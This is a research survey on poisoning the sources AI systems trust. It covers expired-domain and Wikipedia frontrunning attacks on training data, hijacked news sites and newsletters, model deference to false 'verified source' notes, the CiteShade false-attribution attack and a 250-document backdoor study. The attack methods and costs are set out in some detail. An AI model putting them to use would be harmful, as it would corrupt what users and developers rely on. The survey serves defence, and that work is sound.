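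Some systems check whether the addresses they cite still open, but this doesn't detect an expired domain that a spammer has bought. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) measured how often cited addresses fail to open and reports rates between 5.4% and 8.8% for six older models with web search. A lapsed domain with no buyer would fail such a check, although the empty site is harmless. Once a spammer buys the domain, the page opens normally and passes the check, even though the site is now dangerous.

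### Split-view poisoning

Carlini and colleagues were the first to measure this risk for training data. They studied image collections that maintainers publish only as an index, which lists a web address and a caption for each image. In *split-view poisoning*, an attacker changes a web page after it was checked, so that later visitors receive different content. Anyone who buys an expired domain in the index can do this without knowing when a developer will download the images, because every later download gets the new content.

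The researchers looked up every domain in ten image collections, from two data centres, in May and August 2022. They counted a domain as expired only if all four lookups found no record of it. They later added three newer collections. The share of data on expired domains ranged from 0.09% to 6.48%:

| Collection | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% |
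| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% |

Older collections tend to be more exposed because more of their domains have had time to lapse, but new ones are exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that someone could buy for less than $1,000 in total.

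Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 40,000 images) or of COYO-700M would have cost only $60. To find out whether anyone still downloaded the ten collections from the original addresses, the researchers bought six expired domains from each and recorded the requests. To exclude ordinary web crawlers, they ignored visitors who requested only a few of the listed images or mostly requested other things. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They returned an error message each time, so nobody received altered data.

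The researchers tested the effect on a model by changing images in their own copy of LAION-400M. To make a model mistake a particular picture for an apple, for example, they would find 1,000 captions containing the word "apple" and replace the accompanying images with that picture. They could not change the captions, which are fixed in the index. The 1,000 images made up 0.00025% of the collection, and the method worked for 60% of the ten labels they tried. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter classify harmless pictures as obscene and succeeded with about 90% of ten pictures.

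The tests used image models, so the results don't show how many altered news pages it would take to make a language model treat a false report as true. The percentages are also rough, because each test had only ten targets. But the experiment showed that someone could afford the necessary domains, which cost at most $1,000 for each test.

### Frontrunning poisoning

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages, so an attacker can change them without waiting for the domain to expire. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random moment is unlikely to be there when somebody copies the page. In *frontrunning poisoning*, the attacker alters an openly editable page just before a scheduled copy. The copy then keeps the false text permanently, even if volunteers soon correct the live page.

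At the time of the study, Wikipedia made its snapshots by copying articles in a regular order on a public schedule. Carlini and colleagues could predict to within about half an hour when it would copy a given article. An edit made too late misses the snapshot, and volunteers may undo one made too early. The researchers estimated that an attacker who made one edit to every English article, timed to balance these risks, could get false text into the snapshots of 6.5% of them. The share was higher for 22 of the 35 other languages they examined, reaching 25.3% for one.

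The researchers calculated the 6.5% from past edits. They made no false edits themselves because they thought it unethical. They also acknowledged that Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried to alter so many articles. But an attacker who cared about one article could try again at every snapshot. The estimate is best read as the chance that a single attempt on an ordinary page succeeds, before Wikipedia takes any special precautions.

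Sites with comment sections also let strangers add text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. It found comments on about 6,200 of them (3.4%) and concluded that text posted in comments can reach training data. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them, and only some kinds of planted text survived that step. The study also tested automated advertisements as a way to plant text, but they did not work.

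### Stored hashes and delayed snapshots

Carlini and colleagues proposed a defence against each attack. Against split-view poisoning, the maintainer publishes a hash $h_i = H(x_i)$ of each image $x_i$ with its address. A developer who later downloads $x_i'$ from that address keeps it only if

$$H(x_i') = h_i$$

A buyer of the domain can't produce a different image with the same hash, so the attack fails. But the check also rejects many harmless images. The researchers had the original CC-3M files from 2018 and compared them with what the same addresses returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online.

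A hash that ignores small visual changes would keep more images. But an attacker can craft a picture to fool it, so the researchers didn't consider it a real defence.

After the researchers contacted the maintainers, six collections began to publish full hashes, and the most popular download program gained an option to check them. LAION made the check optional because many users prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one. Three large collections released after the study first appeared had no hashes at all. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, still lists expired links and brief Wikipedia edits among the practical weaknesses, but it relies on the 2023 findings rather than new measurements.

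Stored hashes would work even less well for live news. Editors update a developing story several times a day, so nearly every article would fail the check. Hashes work better for finished material, such as court judgments, old articles and published statistics, where any change is worth examining.

The defence against frontrunning is to make the attacker keep the false text in place for longer. Let $\Delta$ be the time that volunteers need to find and remove a bad edit. If false text has to survive for longer than $\Delta$ to get into the snapshot, most of it won't. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a whole day, so that nobody knows when a given page is due. With an average $\Delta$ of 2.5 hours, this would protect

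$$1 - \frac{2.5}{24} \approx 90\%$$

of articles from a single false edit. Or Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Editors eventually undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the share that gets through would fall from 50% to 10%. Obscure articles and languages with few volunteers would still be at greater risk, as would any false edit subtle enough for the volunteers to accept.

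A news system could also wait before it uses a surprising item. An hour's delay would have been enough for the false AP tweet and the false PAP dispatch, because staff disclosed that they were false or withdrew them much sooner. When the news is true, though, the system's answer would be an hour old. Waiting doesn't help against a lapsed domain, however long the delay, because it relies on someone honest watching the page and correcting it. At the revived Tidings, only the people who had faked the page could correct it.

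### Why a changed page is a poor alarm

Raising an alert whenever a page no longer matches its earlier version can flag most domains within months. To look for real attacks on LAION-400M, Carlini and colleagues compared the images at its release in November 2021 with their own download from April 2022, using a model that scores how similar two pictures are. After five months, 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains (73%) hosted at least one changed image.

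The researchers then inspected a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. This is evidence against widespread attacks, but only weak evidence against rare ones. If 1 in 10,000 of the changed domains had been malicious (410 in all), a random sample of 3,000 would have had about a 74% chance of missing them all.

A change in content is more informative when the domain also has a new owner. On CC-3M, where the researchers had the original files, they found three domains that hosted more than ten of the images, had changed content and had a recent purchase date. One belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. The other two still had their original owners, who had briefly let the registration lapse and had also re-encoded their images. None of the three was an attack, but the search left few enough domains for a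 person to check in an afternoon.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the second signal helps. Suppose strangers have hijacked 10 of 10,000 domains, and the content has changed on all 10 and on 73% of the rest. An alert for changed content fires about 7,300 times, and about 1 alert in 730 is correct. Now suppose that all 10 hijacked domains and 1% of the rest have a new registration date, and that a new date makes the content of an unhijacked domain no more likely to have changed. An alert that requires both signals fires about 83 times, and about 1 alert in 8 is correct.

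### What registration records and archived copies reveal

Anyone can look up a domain in WHOIS, a public record of registrations. An entry normally gives the company that sold the registration and the date it began, and it may name the holder. If a newspaper has been online since 1998 but its domain registration dates from last spring, the discrepancy is worth investigating.

The registration date can wrongly suggest a change of owner or fail to show a real one. As the CC-3M search found, an owner who forgets to pay and then recovers the domain may look like a new one. A domain generally keeps its original date when its owner sells it privately or when the registration company auctions it before deleting the old entry, so the sale of TUAW might have left no trace in the date. Many owners also hide their names for privacy. The padlock in a browser can't replace the registration record, because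 it confirms only that the visitor has reached the domain, and Carlini and colleagues easily obtained the necessary certificates for the domains they had bought.

Archived copies can help when the registration record doesn't show a change. Digitaloft used Archive.org, which keeps dated copies of web pages, to identify the arts charity's old site, and the switch from art to casinos was obvious. The change at the Tidings would have been harder to spot because the revived site had the old name and still covered Oregon. An archived staff page would have revealed the change, since eight new reporters had replaced the old newsroom at once. Phone calls to the reporters and the supposed owner were still needed to settle the matter.

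A language model can make some of these checks if its developer gives it the tools. *Can LLMs Reason About Brand Ownership?* (2026) tested models with and without web search and a WHOIS lookup. In one task, models listed domains belonging to each of 36 well-known brands, without the lookup. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked from memory alone, 82% of the domains it listed were correct, compared with 58% when it used web search. Accuracy fell from 74% to 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but rose slightly, from 77% to 80%, for the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash. Web search is evidently an unreliable way for a model to find out who owns a domain. Memory is also unreliable when ownership has changed since training, so it makes more sense for ordinary software to fetch the registration date and compare it with the last one on file.

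The cheapest protection is to keep paying for the domain, but a closed newspaper may have nobody left to do it. A reader who commented on Kennedy's post suggested that a charity for local journalism take over the names of closed papers and put up a single page saying the paper no longer exists. For a renewal fee, this would have kept strangers from acquiring the Tidings' address, though it would not have helped with TUAW, whose owners chose to sell.

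## How much AI systems rely on a source they trust

The harm a corrupted trusted source does to an AI system's users depends on how readily the system repeats what the source publishes. The damage could be limited if the model learned the right answer in training, or if its search also returns documents that contradict the false one, but experiments from 2026 suggest that neither is a dependable protection.

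### A wrong answer from a "verified source"

Kumar and Chopra asked eight models trivia questions in three versions. The first had no note about the answer. The second had a note crediting the correct answer to "the verified source", and the third had the same note with a wrong answer. For the questions a model had answered correctly without a note, they counted how often it switched to the wrong answer in the third version.

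| Model | Wrong answers without a note | Correct answers overturned by the false note |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

Gemini's result covers only the roughly 77% of its answers that the scoring program could read, compared with more than 90% for every other model. Kumar and Chopra still regard Gemini as a real exception, since the same prompt worked on the other seven models. If they are right, a model can resist this kind of note, but the experiment doesn't explain how Gemini did.

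The same wrong answer usually had much less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert than when it came from a verified source. On 1,024 questions, the source raised GPT-5.4's share of wrong answers by 34.5 percentage points, while the user lowered it by 3.1. For Grok-4.20, the source added 79.6 points and the user added 0.8. The gap was small for Qwen3.5, and OLMo-2 responded about equally to both. Developers now train models not to agree with users automatically, but this training evidently doesn't always carry over to sources.

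Kumar and Chopra also examined the internal activity of three open models. In each, they found one pattern that appeared when the prompt cited a source and another when a user made the claim. Removing the source pattern cut agreement with the false source by 64 to 78 points, while removing the user pattern cut it by 11 at most. A related method reduced Qwen3.5's wrong answers from 42.7% to 5.2%. Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the altered models would still accept a correct statement from a source. A defence that also made a model ignore good sources would be of little use to a news system.

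The false note named no publisher and offered no evidence, and Kumar and Chopra put it straight into the prompt. A chatbot that searches the web would first have to find the false article, and might also find others that contradict it. The experiment is closer to the case of a system whose developer has labelled a feed "verified" and which has no other information on the subject. The 45% to 88% range therefore does not estimate how often a hacked newspaper would fool a chatbot.

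Some deference to sources is sensible. GPT-5.4 got 7.9% of the questions wrong without a note. Suppose, as an invented example, that a source is right 99% of the time, that its errors are independent of the model's, and that one of the two is right whenever they disagree. The source would then be right in about 89% of the disagreements, so the model would do better to follow it. If a compromise cut the source's accuracy to 50%, the model would be right in about 92% of them. Deference helps only while the source is more accurate than the model, and the model can't tell from the word "verified" whether it still is.

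### The influence of a publisher's name

Models also favour particular publishers even without a note about verification. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models, mostly small and older, on pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but carried different outlets' names. When asked which story had the higher journalistic standards, many models consistently chose the same outlets. Larger models had stronger preferences, and preferences varied more between news outlets than between academic journals or online shops.

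Khan and colleagues then used real articles about 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects reports from the political left, centre and right. They hid the outlets' names, showed them, or swapped them between articles. Swapping the names noticeably changed which articles the models picked. The models picked right-leaning articles more often when they appeared under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce the bias and sometimes made it stronger.

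This suggests that a false story on a hijacked site would have an advantage over the same story on an unknown site. But the models were choosing which article to recommend, which is different from accepting a claim as true. Khan and colleagues also did not plant any false claims.

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in newer models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Twelve models searched the web for products, hotels and academic papers. The study compared pairs of results in which one met one more of the user's requirements than the other. In cases where the model chose only one of the two, it chose the worse result 68% of the time (the median across models and tasks) when that result came from a site it favoured and the better one came from a site it tended to avoid. When the sites were reversed, it chose the worse result 2%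 of the time.

In a separate test, Song and colleagues kept the text of each result the same and swapped the sites' names and addresses. A favoured site's label raised a result's chance of selection by 19 to 65 points for products and by 9 to 21 points for papers. In nine of eleven models, the web address alone produced more than 80% of the effect of showing all the information about the source. Anyone who buys a lapsed domain gets the real address and probably most of this advantage, even without copying the old site's design. The experiment did not include news, where a model may have other reasons to doubt a startling claim.

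To explain how these preferences arise, Song and colleagues also trained three small models to choose the better of two products, each labelled with the name of an invented shop. In one version, the same shop had the better product in 80% of the training pairs. When the models later compared equally good products, they chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time. This preference did not appear when each shop had the better product in half of the training pairs. A model can therefore learn to favour a source that was reliable in the past and keep favouring it when it is no longer better than the alternatives.

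Missing information strengthened the effect. When a user asked for a certain price and the listing gave none, models sometimes assumed a favoured shop would be cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products reduced the preference by 3 to 28 points in the five models that Song and colleagues tested. A news article that cites no documents or named witnesses may benefit from its publisher's name in a similar way, although the study did not test this.

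A general instruction that the web address had nothing to do with the price barely changed the five models' choices. Telling them that the less favoured shop was usually cheap lowered their preference by 7 to 23 points. If the same holds for news, a specific warning that hackers controlled an outlet on Tuesday may work better than general advice to be careful with sources.

### Claims that the model cannot check from memory

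A model may remember the answer to a trivia question, but breaking news usually concerns events after its training. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on a question it couldn't answer from memory. The model had to give the colour code of an invented item, or abstain if it had too little information. Bronder planted a false code in different parts of the conversation, including a *tool result*, the text a model gets back from a program such as a search engine or database.

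In the first study, the model always abstained when nothing in the conversation gave a code for the item. It never accepted a false code from an earlier statement by the assistant, but it accepted one from a tool result in 14 of 24 trials. In a repeat of the experiment four days later, it again never accepted the code from the assistant's statement but accepted it from the tool result in 7 of 24 trials, so the size of the effect was unstable.

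In the third study, Bronder told the model in advance to inspect two records, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text, and put both in the same message. The model accepted the false code in 57 of 60 trials when it came from the tool and in all 60 when it came from plain text, so the tool format does not explain why the claim was persuasive here. The model may instead accept a record because the task tells it to consult that record. Many developers introduce a licensed news feed in the same way.

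A warning label did not help in one version of the first study, where the tool result included the label "unchecked", two cautions and other added fields. The model still accepted the false code in 15 of 24 trials. It accepted the correct code in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 of 12 without the added fields. There were few trials and this version changed several things at once, but the results are a reason to test such labels before relying on them.

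In a separate run, Bronder gave the model a tool for checking the code. The model used the tool in all 144 conversations and accepted none of the 96 false codes. The tool always returned the right answer, so this result shows only that the model used a reliable second source well. All the experiments used a single model and one artificial task, in which nothing about a code itself could make it seem more or less plausible. A model would find more to question in a false report of a bank collapse.

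### Ranking websites by authority

A developer can make a model discard documents from little-known or disreputable sites. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) tested how well five small and medium-sized open models could do this. It measured a site's authority by PageRank, a score that rises when other important sites link to it. Given only the domain names, the best model's rankings had a correlation of about 0.75 with PageRank, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When a model compared several domains at once, adding text from their pages usually made the rankings worse.

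Yao and colleagues then collected 120 yes-or-no questions on subjects such as medicine and current affairs. For each question they chose ten web pages from a mix of sites with high and low PageRank. Without a filter, the models answered 51% to 58% of the questions correctly, little better than guessing. When each model first rated the sites and read only the pages from the highest-rated ones, accuracy rose to between 63% and 77%. Selecting pages by their relevance to the question helped much less and often reduced accuracy.

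This is good evidence that a filter can help against unreliable sites. It should also work against something like the Pravda Network, whose domains have weak reputations. But the filter rated sites only by web address, so a respected newspaper would keep its rating after being hacked. The filter might even remove a smaller site that reported the story correctly. In the strictest version, the model read only one page, so a compromised article could determine the whole answer.

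PageRank is also slow to change. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that new authoritative sites can take time to gain a high score, and old links can likewise keep a lapsed domain's score high. None of the 120 questions tested a compromised domain, so the improvement in accuracy is not evidence of protection against one.

### Approved sources and open search

An institution can go further and restrict the system to sources its staff have approved. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with open web search before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. The study examined Evrópuvefur, a public service that answers questions about the EU. Google's Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles the service's editors had approved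 and once from the open web. Five social science students who knew about European affairs reviewed most of the answers.

The reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers, usually because they thought it untrustworthy. The figure was 6% for the approved articles, but the reviewers could object to those only for being out of date, so the figures are not directly comparable. The web answers addressed the question in 91.5% of reviews, compared with 48.5% for answers from the approved articles. Those articles dated from 2011 to 2013, and when they had too little information, the system usually reported this.

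Among the answers that addressed the question, the reviewers judged 89% of those from approved articles and 85% of those from the web to be factually accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. As a rough estimate from these figures, the approved articles would produce about 43 accurate answers and 5 inaccurate ones for every 100 questions, while the web would produce about 78 accurate answers and 14 inaccurate ones. Restricting the system to approved articles would therefore avoid about 9 inaccurate answers but lose about 35 accurate ones. That may be worthwhile for a medical service, but probably not for a general news assistant.

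Einarsson and colleagues also tested whether listing trusted sites in the model's instructions would be enough to limit its citations to those sites. With the list, 21% of its citations went to the listed sites, compared with 12% without it. An operator who wants to exclude other sites therefore needs software that blocks them. Other methods, such as weighting documents by type of source, are more restrictive than a list in the prompt but less restrictive than blocking.

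Web answers with a source the reviewers had rejected did not differ significantly from other web answers in how well they read or how often they addressed the question. But the reviewers rated them lower on whether they were fit to publish with minor edits. An editor who reads only the finished answer would therefore notice at most part of the problem.

The study did not include a hacked or hijacked source. How an approved list affects that risk depends on how the operator stores the material. An archive copied in 2013 is safe from later changes to the website, but it becomes dated. A list of approved live websites stays current, but if an attacker takes over one of them, a short list leaves the system with fewer other sources that might contradict it.

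### Errors credited to an honest source

*CiteShade* (Guo, 2026) shows that an attacker can make an AI system give a false answer and credit it to a trusted source that does not contain it. Looking for the mistake in the cited source can therefore lead to the wrong publisher. The attack adds false attribution to the knowledge-corruption attack that Zou and colleagues introduced in *PoisonedRAG*.

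The attacker in these tests controlled one document, and the model still received the documents with the correct answer. Guo tested six open models on questions that required information from several documents and reports that the share of wrong answers rose from 1% to 68%. The share of answers that were both wrong and credited to the chosen trusted source ranged from zero for a model that did not produce citations in the standard format to 84% for the model that cited sources most readily.

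This is possible because a citation is usually part of the text that the model generates. The model may cite a source that is prominent in the context or relevant to the question, even if the claim came from another document. To find the cause, Guo removed the documents one at a time and measured how much the answer changed. In every case measured, the attacker's document had the greatest influence. Checking whether the cited source supports the answer is not enough to identify the document that caused it, because that check does not examine the other documents.

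In a news system, one corrupted source could damage an honest source's record. If an operator counts errors by citation, a good newspaper's rating may fall while the compromised source's rating stays the same. Operators can reduce this risk by saving all the documents behind each answer and repeating Guo's removal test when they learn of an error. Guo wrote the attacking documents to produce false credits, so an ordinary false news story would probably cause them less often. The tests also used a fixed set of documents and did not measure how often a live search would find the attacker's page.

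### False information in training data

The experiments so far concern text that a model reads when it answers a question. A compromised source can also affect training, where its articles are a tiny part of the data. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in language models of several sizes. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, which in this case made the models produce gibberish.

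One compromised site could easily publish that many documents, as the revived Ashland Daily Tidings did every month. But 250 false articles would not necessarily make a model repeat a false report as fact. The trigger in the study was an unusual phrase, so the rest of the training data contained little about it, whereas many accurate accounts would contradict a false claim about a famous event. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and the result may not hold for much larger models or more complicated behaviour.

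In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) measured this competition between true and false statements. They continued training models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on new text, as developers do to update a model. The text covered 52 facts in various styles, including news and encyclopedia articles. Each fact had a true version and a plausible false one, such as Marseille instead of Paris as the capital of France.

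When 10% of the training statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to 27% to 33% when half the statements were false, and to more than 55% when at least 90% were. (The paper's abstract reports more than 55% for the whole range from 50% to 100%, but its detailed results do not support that.) The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones and did not become more hesitant. The changes also tended to happen suddenly after long periods of stability, so a test early in an update could miss them.

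These percentages are far too high as estimates for a hacked newspaper. The models were small by current standards, and their training text contained only statements about the chosen facts, whereas a real update would include much unrelated material. The balance of statements about a particular fact still matters. One outlet would barely shift that balance for the capital of France, although a network of sites repeating the same claim would shift it more. If only one newspaper covered a local council vote, that newspaper may supply all the evidence about it.

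It is less clear whether obscure facts are easier to corrupt. Churina and colleagues found that answers about concrete, familiar facts changed more than answers about specialised or dated ones. However, the models had already learned something about these subjects before the false statements were introduced. The experiment did not test how readily a model would learn a false answer about a new local story, where it would have no earlier answer to overwrite.

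## What provenance checks can and cannot establish

A system that gives extra weight to a publisher's name needs a way to confirm that the name is genuine. The usual tool is the *digital signature*, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. Signatures work well against strangers impersonating the publisher, but they don't reveal when an intruder uses the publisher's own computers to sign content, as happened to the Kyiv Independent on 4 November 2026.

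### How signatures and certificates work

To sign documents, a publisher first generates two linked numbers: a *private key*, which it keeps secret, and a *public key*, which it shares with everyone. A program then computes each document's hash and combines it with the private key to produce a signature. Anyone with the document can recompute the hash and use the public key to check whether the signature matches.

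A toy version of RSA, a widely used method, shows the arithmetic. Let the public key be the pair $n = 33$ and $e = 3$, and the private key $d = 7$. If the document's hash is 4, the signature is

$$s = 4^7 \bmod 33 = 16$$

where "mod 33" means the remainder after dividing by 33. The reader, who knows only the public key, computes

$$16^3 \bmod 33 = 4$$

and sees that the result matches the hash. If someone altered the document so that its hash became 5, the old signature would still give 4 and the check would fail. With numbers this small, anyone could work out that the private key is 7. Real keys use an $n$ of at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the private key from a public key of that size.

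The reader still has to know whose public key it is, since an impostor can generate a pair of keys and claim they are the BBC's. A *certificate* is a signed statement that a key belongs to a certain name. A company called a *certificate authority* issues it after checking the applicant, and the reader's software has a list of authorities it accepts. Certificates have an expiry date, and the authority can *revoke* one early, for example if someone steals the key.

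A pass therefore proves that someone used the private key on exactly this content, and that an authority had linked the key to the name. It doesn't show who told the computer to use the key. Many organisations let a server sign automatically, so an intruder who can log in to the system behind that server can get a genuine signature without seeing the key.

### Encrypted web connections

Browsers and crawlers open secure web pages through TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind the padlock symbol. The server sends a certificate containing its domain name and signs fresh data to show that it holds the matching private key. The two computers agree on temporary keys, which they use to encrypt the page and detect any changes made on the way. heise online's *Photo news*, a column on a German technology site, explains that a site has to renew its certificate regularly and that the certificate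 can be revoked.

Passing a TLS check proves that the page came from a server with a key for that domain and that nobody altered it in transit. Someone who controls a café's wireless network, for example, can't insert a false paragraph into an article on its way to a customer's laptop. But TLS protects only the connection and doesn't sign the article. A crawler that saves the page has no signature to show later, so people who use the saved copy have to trust whoever made it.

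TLS doesn't show who wrote the page or who runs the site. Many certificate authorities check only that the applicant controls the domain, so the buyer of a lapsed domain can get a new certificate as easily as the old owner did.

### Signed requests and signed feeds

A crawler can sign its request for a page so that the publisher can distinguish an AI company's real crawler from a program using its name. The signature provides no evidence about the page the crawler receives. An AI developer that buys news needs a signature on the items the supplier sends.

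Some suppliers and customers share a secret key. The supplier uses it to compute a short code from each item, and the customer repeats the calculation. If the codes don't match, the item was altered or came from someone without the key. But the customer could have produced the same code, so the code can't settle a later dispute about what the supplier sent. A signature made with the supplier's private key can settle one, because the customer doesn't have that key.

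With either method, the signed data should include the time and a serial number. Otherwise, someone could record a genuine report of a bank's collapse and resend it years later, and it would still pass the check. The agency also needs to sign withdrawals, so that the customer's software can delete a story as soon as the agency withdraws it without letting outsiders delete true ones.

What a signature check can detect also depends on where the supplier adds the signature. If AFP's delivery system signed each story, the check would catch a false story that a hacker had used a stolen password to put on a client's server. But the delivery system would sign a false story that an intruder had entered in the newsroom's software.

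Official alert services face a similar problem. The Kyiv Independent reports that three days before the attack on the paper, hackers sent false warnings of nuclear strikes and street fighting through the app that Ukrainians use for air raid alerts. Clearing them took about an hour. The paper does not describe how the hackers got in, but if they used the service's own controls, a signature on each alert would not have helped.

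### Signed email

Email originally had no check on the sender, so anyone could put a newspaper's address in the "From" line. *DomainKeys Identified Mail* (DKIM) has the sending server hash the message body and sign that hash together with selected header lines, such as the sender and subject. The signature names a domain, and the recipient's mail server checks it using a public key that the domain's owner publishes in the domain name system. SPF tests whether a domain has authorised the sending server, and DMARC tests whether the authenticated domain matches the one in the address the reader sees.

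A passed signature check proves that a system with the domain's signing key sent the email and that the signed parts have not changed. Unlike a saved web page, a saved email keeps its signature, so the recipient can check it again for as long as the domain publishes the key. But newspapers often have an outside mailing service sign for them, and anyone with the right password to that service can email every subscriber in the newspaper's name.

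### The attack on the Kyiv Independent

The hackers got into the paper's content management system and one of its newsletter services. According to the paper, they sent the first email at 1 a.m. on 4 November. It was in Russian and claimed that President Zelensky had launched a nuclear warhead at Kyiv after meeting Vladimir Putin. They sent a second email in Russian at 2.30 p.m., one in English at 3.05 p.m. and then another in Russian. The paper says the afternoon emails contained false claims about a physical attack on Zelensky. The hackers also posted similar messages on the website, but staff deleted them immediately.

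Before the paper published its explanation, a journalist at Portal Obronny, a Polish defence news site, examined the email headers, which record how a message travelled. The journalist reported that the messages had come from the paper's own mailing system and had passed the standard authentication checks. The journalist's article doesn't name the checks, but DKIM is normally one of them. Olga Rudenko, the paper's editor-in-chief, later confirmed that the messages came from its real systems, so readers could not tell them from genuine newsletters by the sender's address.

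Gândul, a Romanian news site, lists arrival times within ten minutes of those the paper gives, though Portal Obronny puts the false claims in a different order. Gândul also reports that Rudenko emailed readers at 3.03 a.m. to apologise and to say that staff had found the breach and were repairing it. The hackers sent their next email more than eleven hours later. Over about fourteen hours, subscribers received at least four false messages and a true one in the paper's name, and all of them would presumably have passed authentication.

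Gândul reported that the first false email landed in the spam folder. Spam filters usually check the wording, links and unusual sending patterns as well as authentication, so the filter may have flagged something that the signature could not reveal. But this is only one outlet's report, and filters also misplace legitimate newsletters, so it does not show that spam filters generally stopped the attack.

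### Content Credentials, step by step

*Content Credentials* are signed records that accompany a picture, recording or document. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body, maintains the technical standard, which is described in C2PA (2026). Suppose a news agency wants to publish a photograph of a flooded street.

The agency's software creates a *manifest*, which contains statements called assertions. These may name the camera, list edits such as cropping, or disclose the use of AI. Later editors can remove some assertions but can't rewrite them. When someone edits the picture with compatible software, the new version gets its own manifest, which refers to the old one.

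**Content hash and signature.** One assertion contains a hash $h$ of the photograph. The software puts a hash of every assertion into a list called the *claim* and signs the claim with the private key $sk$:

$$h = H(\text{photo}), \qquad C = \big(H(a_1), \dots, H(a_n)\big), \qquad \sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}(C)$$

Here $a_1$ to $a_n$ are the assertions, $C$ is a simplified version of the claim and $\sigma$ is the signature. If someone alters a street sign in the photograph, $h$ no longer matches it. If they also replace $h$, the assertion that contains it no longer matches the claim, and if they rewrite the claim, the signature no longer verifies. They can still delete the manifest, which leaves a picture with no credentials.

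**Trust list.** The manifest includes the signer's certificate, which a program called a validator checks against a list of certificate authorities it accepts. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) distinguishes two successful results. "Valid" means the credential is intact and nobody has tampered with the content, although the signer may not be on C2PA's list. "Trusted" means the signer is also on the list. An impostor could set up their own certificate authority and get a valid result, so a system that treats "valid" as approval would be easy to fool.

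**Time stamp.** A certificate expires, but people may want to check a news photograph decades later. An independent *time-stamping authority* can sign a statement that the signature existed at a certain time, and the validator can then check whether the certificate was valid at that time. The signer may also add its own date, but C2PA does not treat that date as trusted. Even a trusted time stamp does not establish when the pictured event happened, because a photograph from 2019 can be signed and time-stamped today.

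**Revocation.** The authority that issued a certificate can revoke it if it is no longer safe to rely on, and validators can look up its status online. The standard aims to let them tell whether the certificate was still good at the time of signing, so the revocation date matters. If hackers steal a key on Monday and the authority revokes the certificate only from Thursday, content they signed and time-stamped on Tuesday may still pass.

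None of these steps tests whether the street was flooded. C2PA (2025) acknowledges that Content Credentials do not establish whether provenance data is true, and that the record may have gaps. Someone may edit a picture without updating its record, and users may still trust the picture because a later signer has added a new credential. If a newspaper signs a doctored picture from a stranger, the credential may therefore prove only that the newspaper published it, and the record may not show the doctoring.

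### How a Nikon camera signed pictures it had not taken

On 27 August 2025 Nikon (2025) announced new software for its Z6III camera that included the Nikon Authenticity Service, which was supposed to make images more credible by signing them. The company suspended the service nine days later, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

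Adam Horshack, who owned two of the cameras, had found a way to make one sign a picture taken with another. Videomaker's *Nikon announces temporary suspension of its Authenticity Service* describes the steps. Horshack used the camera that lacked the signing feature to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!". He then put the memory card into the other camera and used its multiple-exposure mode to combine the picture with a blank one, taken with the lens cap on. The result looked just like the first picture but had a Nikon signature, and a public verification tool accepted it as genuine.

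Horshack then wrote software that could convert any digital picture to Nikon's file format. In PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), he describes getting the camera to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane. The suspension had stopped new users from installing certificates but did not disable those already on cameras.

Nikon later announced that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But a revocation works only if the validator looks it up and acts on it, so Nikon could not guarantee that every website would reject the forgeries. Horshack showed that some test sites still accepted them, according to heise online. Both heise online and PetaPixel said that Nikon could not solve the problem alone.

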